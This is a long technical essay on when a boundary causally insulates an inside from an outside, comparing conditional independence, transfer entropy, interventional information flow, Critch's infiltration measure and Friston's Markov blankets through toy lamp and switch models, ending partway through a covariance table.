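In the remaining models, the outside affects the inside, but an observer sees no sign of it. Let V be a hall lamp controlled by two switches, B in the door frame and E in the garden shed. The lamp is on when exactly one switch is up, so V = B XOR E. Nobody has ever touched the switch in the shed, so E has always been 0.

A lamp V is controlled by a door switch B and a shed switch E. In the records, the shed switch never moves, and the lamp is on exactly when the door switch is up. A variable that never changes cannot give information about anything, so I(V;E | B) = 0 and screening off holds. But if an experimenter tapes the door switch in place and flips the shed switch, the lamp changes every time. Insulation fails as badly as it can, because its definition covers every setting of E, while the definition of screening off covers only the settings that occur.

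Suppose instead that somebody leaves the shed switch up once in a thousand moments, independently of the door switch. The states of the lamp and the door switch together reveal the position of the shed switch, so I(V;E | B) equals the full uncertainty about E, h(0.001), or about 0.011 bits. If the shed switch is up only once in a million moments, this falls to about 0.00002 bits. The switch has the same influence in all these cases and differs only in how often it is used. An observer who takes 1,000 independent records at the higher frequency still has a 37% chance of never seeing the switch up.

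Kořenek, Sanda and Hlinka (2025) show in *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy* that such figures depend strongly on how the inputs to an XOR are distributed. With two fair inputs, neither gives any information about the output by itself, but each gives 1 bit to someone who knows the other. If the wiring stays the same but the second input is 1 in 80% of cases, the first gives 0.28 bits by itself. The second still gives nothing by itself, and 0.72 bits to someone who knows the first. A small value of I(V;E | B) can therefore mean either a weak effect or a strong effect that is rarely in use. The difference matters for a house with an unlocked back door, or a computer with an open port that no attacker has found yet.

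### A sensor that copies exactly

Suppose a pressure mat on the front step rings the bell exactly when a visitor stands on it. The dog now ignores the bell, but it smells visitors through the gap under the door and barks at them. In this model, B and V each copy E directly. A visitor is present half of the time.

The visitor, the bell and the barking always occur together, so knowing whether there is a visitor gives a full bit of information about whether the dog barks. But someone who knows whether the bell rang already knows whether there is a visitor, so she learns nothing more about the dog by looking at the step. Therefore I(V;E | B) = 0, which means that the bell screens off the dog from the visitor.

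An experimenter can find the bypass by disconnecting the mat and controlling the bell herself. If she keeps the bell silent, the dog still barks whenever she sends a visitor to the step. If she rings the bell while the step is empty, the dog stays quiet. These two combinations never occur in ordinary records, so the records fit a dog that listens to the bell just as well as one that smells the visitor.

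The switch in the shed is likewise undetectable because a combination of values never occurs. When a combination is missing, a researcher who knows the causal graph and has ruled out hidden common causes may still be unable to compute the result of an intervention. *The Causal Description Gap* shows that she can always compute it if every combination of values has a positive probability.

If the sensor is imperfect, observation can still reveal the bypass. When the bell agrees with the mat 99% of the time, I(V;E | B) is h(0.01), or about 0.08 bits. At 99.9% it is about 0.011 bits, the same as for the shed switch that is up once in a thousand moments. So the more accurately a boundary records what is outside, the harder it is to detect a bypass by observation.

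### A hidden mask

The last model uses the hall lamp again, but a hidden switch, M, replaces the switch in the door frame. A machine in a locked cupboard moves M up or down at random, and nobody records its position. The lamp follows V = E XOR M, where E is still the switch in the shed. The front door, B, again does not affect the lamp.

The lamp is on whenever exactly one of M and the shed switch is up. M is up half of the time, so the lamp is on half of the time whether the shed switch is up or down. Observing E therefore gives 0 bits about V, and an experimenter who sets E to 0 and then to 1 finds the lamp on in 50% of moments both times. The boundary passes both tests, screening off and causal insulation, even though moving the shed switch at any moment would change the lamp.

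To describe this influence we need a third notion, the case-by-case one that Galles and Pearl built into their stricter definition. E influences V in a particular case if V would have been different had E been different while B and all background factors stayed as they actually were. Philosophers and statisticians call this a counterfactual claim, and it belongs to the third layer of the causal hierarchy.

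Answering such a question takes three steps, usually called abduction, action and prediction. If the shed switch is down and the lamp is off, the hidden switch must be down (abduction). The shed switch is then put up in the model (action), and with the hidden switch still down, the lamp is on (prediction). The lamp also changes from each of the other three starting points, so E influences V in 100% of cases.

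A lamp with no wire to the shed follows the switch in the cupboard, V = M, so E never influences V. The observer's records are the same for this lamp as for the wired one, and so are the experimenter's results. *The Causal Description Gap* contains a family of models with m such pairs of switch and lamp, each with or without the wire. There are 2^m possible wirings, and every experiment that sets variables to fixed values gives the same distribution for all of them, so no number of these experiments can identify the right one.

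The difference matters in medicine. Suppose that half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients die in a drug trial. The drug may do nothing, or it may save every patient who would have died and kill every patient who would have lived. The trial results would be the same in both cases. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks whether the patients who died untreated would have lived if they had received the treatment. In the imagined trial, none would have if the drug does nothing, and all would have if it reverses every outcome. In the source's own worked example, none would have.

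The weakness of the case-by-case notion is the phrase "as they actually were". Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, illustrate it with a coin tossed once in the actual world and once in an imagined one. A modeller can make the two tosses independent or give them the same result. The coin is fair in each world either way, so she cannot use data from the actual world to choose between them. In the lamp example, moving the shed switch always changes the lamp if the hidden switch keeps its position in the imagined case. If the machine draws a new position instead, the lamp differs half of the time, whether or not anybody moves the shed switch. *Counterfactual spaces* also allows anything in between, as in its example of patients who have the same underlying health in both worlds but some separate luck in each.

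For a real lamp the choice is not arbitrary, because a switch stays where it is until something moves it. This also makes the influence detectable. If the machine in the cupboard acts once a minute, an experimenter can flip the shed switch several times within the minute and see the lamp change each time. She could also open the cupboard and hold the hidden switch still. Ibeling and Icard point out that in a fully deterministic model the interventional facts settle the counterfactual ones. The hidden switch masks the influence from experiments only while its setting is random, out of sight and quick to change.

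Whether an experiment finds an influence can therefore depend on which variables it includes. Park and colleagues call a variable's effect "dormant" if it is absent when that variable is set alone but appears when another is also set. In their example, a third variable equals 0 with probability 1/2, and setting the first variable to 0 doesn't change that probability. Setting the second to 0 lowers it to 1/4, and setting both to 0 lowers it to 1/8. If the model omits the second variable, it also loses the first variable's dormant effect. But if setting a variable alone changes the probabilities, adding other variables to the model won't remove that effect, so a test that finds an influence across a boundary is more conclusive than one that finds none.

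### How much coincidence the models need

The results for the lamps with a common cause and for the alarm do not depend on perfect sensors or exactly fair coins, so the objection that real systems contain neither does not apply to them. The lamps depend on each other at any accuracy other than 50%, although at 60% they share only about 0.001 bits. No choice of probabilities lets an alarm with two states screen off the kitchen from the street while responding to both.

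The unused switch, the exact sensor and the hidden mask do need special probabilities. All three have an arrow from E to V, so they violate faithfulness. In *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024) list three sources of such violations: effects that cancel along different paths, variables that never change, and variables that copy others exactly. They prove that the faithful distributions form a dense open set among all distributions compatible with a given acyclic graph. An arbitrarily small change can therefore make an unfaithful distribution faithful, while a faithful one stays faithful under any small enough change. In the hidden mask, for instance, E must turn the lamp on as often as it turns it off. If the hidden switch is up 60% of the time, an experimenter finds the lamp on 60% of the time with E down and 40% with E up. If E is up half of the time,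 an observer finds about 0.03 bits of mutual information between E and the lamp.

The theorem is about all possible distributions, and Boeken and colleagues warn that it does not automatically carry over to narrower classes. People build many exceptions on purpose, including thermostats, digital logs that copy their input without error, and emergency valves that stay shut for years. Another is the one-time pad, which encrypts a message by XORing each bit with a fair random bit. The result looks the same whatever the message was, and the pad is a hidden mask for anyone without the key. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* gives pairs with causation but no correlation their own category, and its 2017 example uses only two fair coins to produce zero correlation and a causal effect of 1/2. XOR also occurs in biology. Kořenek and colleagues cite work on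 human cortical neurons in which a branch of a single cell produces large spikes when one of two inputs is active, but not when both are.

Near coincidences are a more general problem, since limited data cannot distinguish them from exact ones. With 10,000 observations, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.01. In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) generated random linear models with normally distributed noise and drew the strength of each arrow uniformly between −1 and 1. In graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours per variable, about 90% of the models had at least one partial correlation within 0.01 of zero that the graph did not require to be zero. About 70% had one within 0.001. The share grew with the number of variables and the density of the graph.

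These percentages are high partly because ten variables give 11,520 combinations to check, with 45 pairs and 256 possible conditioning sets for each pair. The risk for one boundary chosen in advance is much lower. Uhler and colleagues also analyse a three-variable system with the same graph as the leaky wall with a meter. If a₁₂ is the effect of the outside on the inside, and a₁₃ and a₂₃ are the effects of the outside and the inside on the meter, the partial correlation that would reveal the bypass is zero when a₁₂ = a₁₃a₂₃. With arrow strengths drawn at random in the same way, it comes within 0.01 of zero in only about 1.4% of cases. Someone testing a membrane they have already identified can mostly neglect this risk, but an algorithm that searches a large system for any set of variables that screens off another set is much more likely to return a false boundary.

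The table lists the five models. The fourth column gives the experimenter's result with B fixed, and the fifth gives the share of cases in which a different E would have produced a different V.

| Model | Rule | I(V;E given B) | Effect of setting E on how often V is 1 | Cases in which E influences V | What the disagreement or concealment requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden common cause | V and E each copy a hidden fair coin with 90% accuracy | 0.32 bits | none | 0% | any accuracy except 50% |
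| Common effect | B = V OR E | 0.19 bits (1 bit with XOR) | none | 0% | both sides affect B |
| Unused channel | V = B XOR E, with E always 0 | 0 (0.011 bits if E is 1 once in a thousand cases) | from 0% to 100%, or the reverse | 100% | E never varies |
| Exact sensor | B = E and V = E | 0 | from 0% to 100% | 100% | B never errs |
| Hidden mask | V = E XOR a hidden fair coin | 0 | none | 100% | the coin is exactly fair |

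## Information measures tried on mechanisms with known causes

The five models describe separate moments, but cells, brains and houses change over time. Researchers usually study them with time series, which are records of the same variables at successive moments, and have devised several measures of how much one series influences another. Applying these measures to a mechanism whose wiring is already known shows whether they track screening off or insulation. Critch's infiltration and exfiltration are measures of this kind, and applying them to known mechanisms shows what his definition assumes.

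### Transfer entropy and two blinking lamps

The best-known measure is transfer entropy, which Schreiber (2000) introduced in *Measuring Information Transfer*. It is the number of bits that one variable's past adds to a forecast of another variable, for someone who already knows the second variable's own past. From the outside to the inside it is

T(E → V) = Σ P(v′, v⁽ᵏ⁾, e⁽ˡ⁾) log₂ [ P(v′ | v⁽ᵏ⁾, e⁽ˡ⁾) / P(v′ | v⁽ᵏ⁾) ],

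where v′ is the next state of the inside, v⁽ᵏ⁾ its last k states and e⁽ˡ⁾ the last l states of the outside. This is a conditional mutual information in which V's past takes the place of the boundary. *Directed Information* (2026) points out that it captures the whole dependence only if V's next state depends on nothing earlier than those k and l states.

Schreiber conditioned on V's past to exclude information that two systems share only because of a common history. He tested the measure on a row of chaotic maps in which each site computes its next value from its own value and that of its left-hand neighbour, so influence can only travel to the right. Even for weak coupling, the transfer entropy was positive to the right and consistent with zero to the left, while time-delayed mutual information was zero in both directions. In a similar row with stronger coupling, the sites settled into a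 pattern that repeats every two steps, and the transfer entropy fell to zero. Schreiber considers this the desired result because the sites no longer exchange new information, although the neighbour's value still made up 18% of the input to each site.

*Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) gives an example in which the same kind of zero is misleading. Suppose a hall lamp and a street lamp are each wired to take the state the other had a minute ago. A coin toss decides which lamp starts on, the other starts off, and they then blink in alternation. One observation of either lamp is enough to predict all its later states, so the other lamp adds nothing to the forecast. The transfer entropy is therefore 0 bits in both directions, although each lamp's state comes entirely from the other. If each lamp were instead wired to switch itself every minute regardless of the other's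 state, the record would be the same. An experimenter can tell the two wirings apart only by intervening, for example by holding the street lamp on for a few minutes. The hall lamp would then stop blinking under the first wiring but not under the second.

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, call this example somewhat unfair because no amount of observation could reveal which wiring is in place. They therefore let the lamps make copying errors, which leave traces in the record. By their formulas, transfer entropy shrinks as the influence becomes more reliable. When each lamp's copying accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, transfer entropy falls from 0.21 to 0.06 bits, even though the information the street lamp's state gives about the hall lamp's next state rises from 0.53 to 0.92 bits. These figures are exact, but estimating transfer entropy from real data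 adds an error in the other direction, since estimates are rarely zero even for unrelated series, as Kirkley (2025) notes in *Transfer entropy for finite data*.

*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2021) traces the failure to a "ghost channel." A forecaster who knows only the hall lamp's past can infer the street lamp's state from it, and then the hall lamp's next state from that. The hall lamp's past has no causal effect on its next state, but the formula counts this predictability as if it did and attributes only the remainder to the street lamp. Ay's repaired measure groups the hall lamp's past states that have the same effect on its next state. None of these past states affects the next one, so they all fall into one group, nothing is subtracted, and the measure attributes the full bit to the street lamp. But a researcher has to know the mechanism to form the groups.

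### Intervening on variables

Ay and Polani's original remedy was to replace conditioning with intervention. Their information flow from the outside to the inside, with the boundary held fixed, is

I(E → V | do(B)) = Σ P(b) P(e | do(b)) P(v | do(e), do(b)) log₂ [ P(v | do(e), do(b)) / Σ P(v | do(e*), do(b)) P(e* | do(b)) ].

The first sum runs over b, e and v, and the sum in the denominator runs over all values e* of the outside. If setting E makes no difference to V once B is fixed, the fraction equals 1 and the flow is zero. An insulated inside therefore always has zero inward flow. For the exact sensor, where the bell and the dog both copied the visitor, the flow is 1 bit although I(V;E | B) is 0.

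For the blinking lamps, the flow from the street lamp to the hall lamp's next state is 1 bit with the first wiring and 0 with the second, provided that the experimenter imposes only the hall lamp's present state. Ay and Polani impose the hall lamp's whole past in their version of the example, which gives 1 bit only at the first step. After that, the street lamp copies a state the experimenter has set, so it no longer varies and the formula gives 0. The result of an interventional measure thus depends on what the experimenter holds fixed.

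Holding a variable fixed can also reveal an influence. In another of Ay and Polani's examples, a coin toss W sets two switches, X and Y, to the same position, and a lamp Z is on when exactly one of them is up. The coin's effects through the two switches cancel, so the lamp is always off and changing the coin alone has no effect on it. But if an experimenter holds Y in place, the coin controls the lamp and the information flow from W to Z is 1 bit. A test that does not hold the boundary fixed could miss an influence that the boundary cancels.

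The circuit also shows that the design of an interventional measure matters. In *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) study a measure equal to the uncertainty about a variable before an intervention minus the average uncertainty after it, and prove that it can be negative. If somebody sets X by hand in this circuit, X no longer matches Y, and the lamp, which was always off, becomes as unpredictable as a fair coin. The measure is then −1 bit, even though X affects the lamp.

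Zero information flow proves insulation only if every state of both the imposed variables and the source has positive probability. Ay and Polani state this condition only for the imposed variables. The formula weights each source state e by how often it occurs, so the flow from the shed switch that nobody has ever touched is zero.

*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) proposes using an interventional measure on boundaries to gauge how reliably a disturbance imposed on one side reaches the other.

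### Cutting the wire

Janzing and colleagues intervene on an arrow instead of a variable. They picture each arrow as a wire. To measure the strength of E → V, they cut the wire and feed the loose end with random values that have the same frequencies as E but no connection with anything else. The causal strength is the divergence between the distributions before and after the cut:

C(E → V) = Σ P(v,e,z) log₂ [ P(v | e,z) / Σ P(v | e*,z) P(e*) ],

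where z stands for the other direct causes of V. In their example, older people are more likely to ask for a vaccine, and it also fails more often in older people. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection means handing out the same number of doses at random. Causal strength measures how much this would change the relation between people's choices, their ages and their infections.

The formula for causal strength differs from that for conditional mutual information, I(V;E | Z), only in its denominator, which weights the values of E by P(e*) instead of P(e* | z). The two measures are equal if E and Z are independent. Otherwise, as Janzing and colleagues prove, conditional mutual information can underestimate causal strength but never overestimate it. If Z determines E, conditional mutual information is zero, whatever effect E has on V. In the blinking lamps example, it is zero although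 the causal strength is 1 bit.

They object that information flow depends on how the causes of V are related to each other. Holding Z fixed also restricts E if Z causes E, but not if E causes Z. Two systems with the same joint distribution and the same mechanism for V can therefore have different information flows, even though their causal strength is the same.

Measuring arrows one at a time can miss redundant causes. Suppose three wires carry the same signal from the street to the hall lamp, and the lamp follows the majority. Cutting any one wire changes nothing, so each arrow has a strength of zero, but cutting all three destroys 1 bit of information. Someone who checks a wall for leaks one at a time could therefore miss several redundant leaks.

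Causal strength is also zero for a channel that nobody uses. Janzing and colleagues considered channel capacity, which is the most information that any choice of inputs could send through the arrow and would be 1 bit for the switch in the shed. They distinguish this "potential influence" from the "factual" influence of the inputs that really occur, and they chose to measure factual influence partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate. Potential influence would be the better measure for a lock, which has to hold even against keys that are rarely tried.

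### XOR and a cellular automaton

Transfer entropy can also be positive when it is debatable whether any information has moved. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016), in *Information Flows?*, describe a system that works like a button that toggles a lamp. Suppose a fair coin decides each minute whether somebody presses the button. The transfer entropy from the button to the lamp is then 1 bit. Yet the button's record gives no information about whether the lamp is on unless one also knows an earlier state of the lamp, and the lamp's past gives none unless one also knows when the button was pressed. One could equally say that the lamp's past contributes the whole bit once the button's record is known. James and colleagues conclude that the bit belongs to the two together and that transfer entropy wrongly assigns it to the button.

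In their second example, a lamp is on if exactly one of two buttons was down a minute ago, and a separate coin toss decides each button's position. The transfer entropy from either button to the lamp is now zero. Conditioning on the other button raises it to 1 bit from each, although the lamp has only 1 bit of uncertainty in total.

To explain both results, James and colleagues divide the information that two sources give about a target into four parts: a redundant part R, which either source could supply; unique parts U₁ and U₂, which only the first or second source supplies; and a synergistic part S, which takes both. The first source gives R + U₁ on its own and U₁ + S once the second is known. Conditioning on the second source therefore removes the redundancy and adds the synergy, rather than simply subtracting the second source's influence. James and colleagues would count only the unique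 part as flow, and they conjecture that Ay and Polani's measure has a similar fault.

In the first example, pressing the button changes the lamp, so how the bit is credited doesn't matter for insulation. In the second, an inspector who sees only one of the buttons has the same problem as in the hidden mask example.

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, compared the measures in a larger system, the cellular automaton called rule 54. It is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and at each step a cell changes its state if at least one of its two neighbours is 1. The row settles into a repeating background, and small disturbances called gliders travel across it. For influence that moves one cell to the right per step, the averages were:

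| Measure | Bits |
|---|---|
| Transfer entropy, given the cell's last 16 states | 0.080 |
| The same, given the other neighbour as well | 0.193 |
| The same, given the other neighbour and only the cell's last state | 0.521 |
| Information flow | 0.523 |

The background pattern repeats every four steps, so a cell's next state can be predicted from its own history and the transfer entropy is almost zero. Transfer entropy is high in the gliders, where the cell's own past is not enough to predict what comes next. Information flow is about equally high in both places, because the same rule operates everywhere and changing a neighbour would change the cell. Lizier and Prokopenko regard both results as correct answers to different questions. They recommend information flow for finding which cells affect which, and transfer entropy for studying the cells' computation.

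The third row of the table, where the observer conditions only on the direct causes of the cell's next state, explains much about Critch's measures. Without a long history, she can no longer reconstruct the neighbour, and the observational measure comes within 0.002 bits of the interventional one. But she has to know what those causes are. Lizier and Prokopenko also measured transfer entropy across two cells per step, faster than any influence can travel in this automaton. It was still positive because the distant cell is correlated with the one in between, and it fell to zero once they conditioned on all the cells in between.

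### Critch's definition

Critch set out his definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). He describes the world as a Markov chain, which means that the future depends on the past only through the present. Its state W at any moment is a complete description of everything, with no simplification. A transition function T(w′ | w) gives the probability of each next state. The state divides without overlap or remainder into four parts, W = (V, A, P, E), where the inside mainly controls A and the environment mainly controls P. With a prime for the next time step, the two measures are

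infiltration = Agg I((V′,A′) ; E | V,A,P)
exfiltration = Agg I((P′,E′) ; V | A,P,E).

"Agg" combines the values from all the time steps, such as by taking their average or maximum. Infiltration is the number of bits that the environment adds to a forecast of the inside and its actions when the present state of the inside and of the whole boundary is already known. It is zero in an ordinary house, where the visitor affects the dog only through the bell.

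Critch requires a living system to have a boundary, and requires the inside and the boundary to make decisions together that keep the system going, including the boundary itself. He represents these decisions by a rule that takes V, A and P as inputs and gives probabilities for the next V and A. Such a rule can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero, since otherwise the environment affects the outcome directly. He doesn't count a crossing as a violation if the organism's own rule opens the boundary, as when two paramecia exchange DNA.

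Another AI safety researcher, Scott Garrabrant, replied that he had been thinking of boundaries as ordinary, symmetric screening off, and that he had realized from Critch's post how serious a mistake this was. He was less happy with the clean division of the boundary into A and P, because some parts of it may be controlled by both sides and others by neither.

Critch writes that the boundary "approximately causally separates" the inside from the environment, and he draws a Pearl-style causal diagram with no arrows bypassing the boundary. His formulas, however, use only probabilities of histories of the world, not interventions. Whether they measure causal separation depends on two conditions.

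### When zero infiltration means insulation

The first condition is that W really is complete. Everything that affects the next state is then already in w, so it makes no difference whether the world arrived at w by itself or an experimenter put it there. For every state w that has positive probability,

P(w′ | do(w)) = T(w′ | w) = P(w′ | w).

A hidden common cause would break this equation, but a complete state leaves none out. Adding up the probabilities over all values of p′ and e′ gives

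P(v′,a′ | do(v,a,p,e)) = P(v′,a′ | v,a,p,e).

Infiltration at a given step is zero exactly when

P(v′,a′ | v,a,p,e) = P(v′,a′ | v,a,p)

for all the combinations of v, a, p and e that occur.

The second condition is that every combination has positive probability, so the last equation covers all possible settings of the environment. An experimenter who holds V, A and P fixed and sets E to any value will therefore find the same probabilities for V′ and A′. So under the two conditions, zero infiltration means that there is no one-step bypass influence. The converse needs only the first condition. If there is no bypass, the transition probabilities for V′ and A′ do not depend on e, and infiltration is zero even if some combinations never occur.

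The result extends to longer periods. If the experimenter holds A and P fixed at every step, each state of the inside depends only on its previous state and the values she has chosen, so the environment never makes a difference. This is inward insulation with the boundary held fixed throughout. The same argument with V and E exchanged connects exfiltration with outward insulation.

Infiltration and exfiltration compare one moment with the next, so they can both be zero even when screening off fails at a single moment. Suppose a fresh coin toss each minute switches two lamps both on or both off. The lamps always match, but knowing the present state of one does not help predict the next state of the other, so both measures are zero. Here Critch's formulas agree with insulation, as he intends in his prose.

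### A missing cause and a missing state

Infiltration can be positive without any bypass if the record leaves out a cause. Suppose that, for the lamps that follow the darkness with 90% accuracy, the darkness lasts for hours while the sensors' errors are new each minute. A researcher with a record of only the lamps and the front door would compute an infiltration of 0.09 bits from the street lamp to the hall lamp, because the street lamp provides additional evidence of whether it is dark.

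A complete state has to include the darkness, most naturally as part of the environment. Infiltration then rises to 0.21 bits. This reflects a real influence, since lighting up the sky would change the hall lamp without touching the door. If the light that reaches the hall sensor counts as part of P, infiltration falls to zero. When the state is complete, a confounder therefore becomes a variable whose effects either pass through the boundary or bypass it.

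A missing cause can also hide a bypass. In James and colleagues' second example, infiltration from either button is zero if the other button is not recorded. *Building causation links in stochastic nonlinear systems from data* (2025) notes more generally that causes left out of a model cannot show up in its results, and for this reason warns against reading transfer entropy as a physical mechanism.

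The blinking lamps show that infiltration can miss a causal link when some states never occur. There is no boundary between the lamps, so A and P drop out and infiltration is I(V′;E | V). One lamp is always on and the other always off, so V determines E and infiltration is 0 even though each lamp copies the other. Observing both lamps on or both off would show how they are wired, but those combinations have probability zero. Lizier and Prokopenko give a more practical case. A short circuit can start a fire if there is flammable material nearby, and so can an overturned oil stove. If the short circuit has never occurred next to flammable material without some other trigger, we cannot learn from the record that it causes fires.

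In the next version, separate coin tosses decide how each lamp starts, so all four combinations occur, and the lamps still copy each other. At any moment V and E are independent, and V′ = E, so Critch's measure is 1 bit. Transfer entropy over two or more past states is still 0, because the hall lamp will next copy the street lamp, which shows what the hall lamp showed a minute ago. If both lamps start off, lamps that copy each other stay off forever, while lamps that switch themselves over blink together. A record of several runs therefore distinguishes the two wirings this time, but transfer entropy is zero for both.

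Critch's measure gives the right answer here because it leaves out the past, which is justified only because W is supposed to be complete. Suppose the hall lamp is on a timer that repeats its state from two minutes earlier, and the street lamp copies the hall lamp with a delay of one minute. The street lamp has no effect on the hall lamp. But if the starting states are random, the record is the same as for the two lamps that copy each other, and I(V′;E | V) is again 1 bit. Transfer entropy gives the right answer this time, while Critch's measure does so only if V includes the timer's memory.

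| Mechanism | Street lamp or button affects the hall lamp | Transfer entropy (long past) | Critch's one-step measure | Information flow and causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps copy each other, opposite starts | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each lamp switches itself over, opposite starts | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamps copy each other, independent starts | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hall lamp on a timer, street lamp copies it | no | 0 | 1 (0 if V includes the timer's memory) | 0 |
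| Button in the street switches the hall lamp over | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All figures are in bits, and those in the last column are calculated by imposing only the present state of the hall lamp. The last column is correct in every row because whoever calculates it already knows the wiring or can experiment on it. No measure computed from the recorded lamps alone could give the correct value for both the third and fourth rows.

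### Which histories have positive probability

The second condition is hard to meet for a complete description of the world, because the world goes through only one history. If that history has probability 1, there is no uncertainty, so infiltration and exfiltration are zero for any division of the world into four parts, and even half a cloud together with a park bench would have a perfect boundary. To get a useful answer, somebody has to also assign some probability to histories that did not happen.

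A reader on the forum where Critch published his definition objected that the result depends on the probability distribution over histories. The reader's example is Lenia, a cellular automaton in which some compact patterns hold together as they glide along. If every history with positive probability contains only a single glider moving through empty space, the world is so simple that many ways of dividing it have low infiltration and exfiltration by accident. If the histories also include projectiles and encounters with other patterns, these accidental boundaries no longer score low, and the remaining ones are closer to the intuitive idea of a boundary that a pattern keeps when something threatens it.

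Even granting this objection, Critch's definition is already causal in a trivial sense. W is the raw state of the world and the distribution covers everything that might happen to the system, so it already contains all the interventions that would occur naturally. But someone has to choose which of these interventions to include, and the definition doesn't settle which. For instance, few people would want to give much weight to a history whose starting conditions are so finely adjusted that everything dissolves into noise, but the formulas don't exclude it.

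The derivation above limits this objection, because the weights do not affect whether infiltration is exactly zero as long as every combination has positive probability. But exact zeros are of little practical use. A comment on *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* (2023) stresses that Critch is interested in approximate boundaries, and *Unsupervised agent discovery* (2025) argues that all real boundaries leak, so we should accept any boundary that leaks less than some small number of bits. With such a threshold, the weights can determine whether a boundary is accepted, as they did for the shed switch that is rarely up.

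One could avoid the weights by computing the largest infiltration that any distribution over E would produce, which is the channel capacity of the bypass. Critch's transition function makes this possible because it gives probabilities for what follows any state, including states that never occur. This measure would detect every unlocked back door, but it would also count every arrangement of the environment that physics permits, however contrived, so probably no membrane or wall would qualify as a boundary.

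The reader concludes that one should start with the stable mechanisms of the world, which in Lenia might be a gun that fires in random directions or a source of scarce food. A causal model of these mechanisms determines which histories are realistic, so it includes a projectile the gun might fire but excludes a state that nothing could bring about. One can then test for separation by intervening in the model, as the Discovering Agents method does to find agents. The model also shows which interventions are worth trying, so one doesn't have to build all of them into a distribution beforehand.

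## Simulations of systems with feedback

Critch's measures compare one moment with the next. Biologists who write about Markov blankets usually mean that the boundary screens off the inside from the outside at a single moment, in systems where the two keep acting on each other through it. Most of this work is based on the free energy principle, a theory developed by Friston and others. It holds that anything that keeps itself apart from its surroundings behaves as if it were inferring their state from the state of its boundary. One premise is that the boundary is a Markov blanket.

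### A blanket in a simulated soup

In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) argued that a Markov blanket is almost inevitable when the parts of a system affect one another only at short range. He reasoned that if distant parts cannot influence each other directly, the parts between them must make them conditionally independent. On this view, the surface of a cell is a Markov blanket, but a candle flame has none because the gas streaming from its surface destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once.

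To illustrate the argument, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 particles. Each has a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" variables that follow the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos. Particles less than one unit apart affect each other's electrochemical variables. Particles also repel each other strongly at close range and attract each other weakly if their electrochemical states agree, and a further force pulls them all towards the centre. Friston picked a third of the particles at random and stopped them from influencing the others electrochemically. After about 1,000 simulated seconds, the particles usually settle into a cluster that keeps moving.

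He then read the boundary off a matrix of couplings. Let A have a 1 in row i and column j if particle j influenced particle i during the last 256 seconds of the run, and a 0 otherwise. From this he computed

M = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA.

The three terms identify each particle's children, parents and co-parents. Friston defined the inside as the eight particles with the largest entries in the leading eigenvector of M, which is a common way to find the most tightly connected cluster. The other particles that M links to these eight formed the blanket, and the rest were the outside.

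The eight inner particles lay close together, surrounded by the blanket. When Friston stopped either the inner particles or the blanket particles from influencing their neighbours electrochemically, the structure broke up. He also found that the activity of the inner particles predicted the movement of external ones. For five of the 82 external particles he tested, the prediction was better than for any of the 82 when he reversed their movements in time.

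These results mostly concern causes. The matrix records which particle acts on which, and disabling a particle is an intervention. The one statistical test measured how much the inside and the outside depend on each other, without conditioning on the blanket. Friston assumed that the blanket screens off the inside, based on Pearl's rule about parents, children and co-parents. That rule holds for graphs without cycles, but the interactions in the soup form many cycles.

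Hipólito, Ramstead and colleagues (2020), in *Markov blankets in the brain*, apply the same reasoning to neurons. In their model, the electrical conductances of two cells affect each other only through the voltages on either side of the synapse, so they treat the voltages as a Markov blanket. They then draw blankets around larger and larger groups of cells, up to networks that span the brain.

This kind of step led Bruineberg and colleagues to separate Pearl blankets, which belong to a scientist's model, from Friston blankets, which are supposed to belong to the world. They call the use of a Pearl blanket "inference with a model". "Inference within a model" treats the organism itself as making the inferences and the blanket as its physical edge. They argue that the literature created a largely new concept for this second project, closer to older ideas about loops of sensing and acting than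 to Bayesian networks.

A Friston blanket in effect has to meet both definitions of a boundary. Three variables are enough to test whether causal insulation implies conditional independence in a system that changes over time.

### Three coupled variables

Let the numbers e, b and v describe the outside, the boundary and the inside. Each decays towards zero at rate 1 and receives its own random kicks, which are just strong enough to give a variable with no other influences a variance of 1. Suppose that neighbours influence each other equally:

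de = (−e + b/2) dt + noise
db = (−b + e/2 + v/2) dt + noise
dv = (−v + b/2) dt + noise

In the steady state the covariances have stopped changing. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, write this condition as

JΣ + ΣJᵀ + 2Γ = 0,

where J contains the couplings, with the decay rates on its diagonal, Σ is the covariance matrix, and Γ is half the covariance of the noise (here the identity matrix). If J is symmetric, the solution is Σ = −J⁻¹Γ. The inverse of Σ is then simply −J, which has a zero wherever two variables are not coupled. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, show that for normally distributed variables a zero between v and e in this inverse is equivalent to a Markov blanket. So b screens off v from e exactly. In numbers, the covariance of e and v is 0.5, each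 has a covariance of 1 with b, and the variance of b is 2. Given b, the covariance of e and v is therefore 0.5 − (1 × 1)/2 = 0.

Now let influence run only inward, with strength 1:

de = −e dt + noise
db = (−b + e) dt + noise
dv = (−v + b) dt + noise

This is the graph of the ordinary house, E → B → V, and nothing bypasses the boundary. Solving the same equation gives these steady-state covariances:

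| | e | b | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| b | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.875 |
| v | 0.25 | 0.875 | 1.875 |

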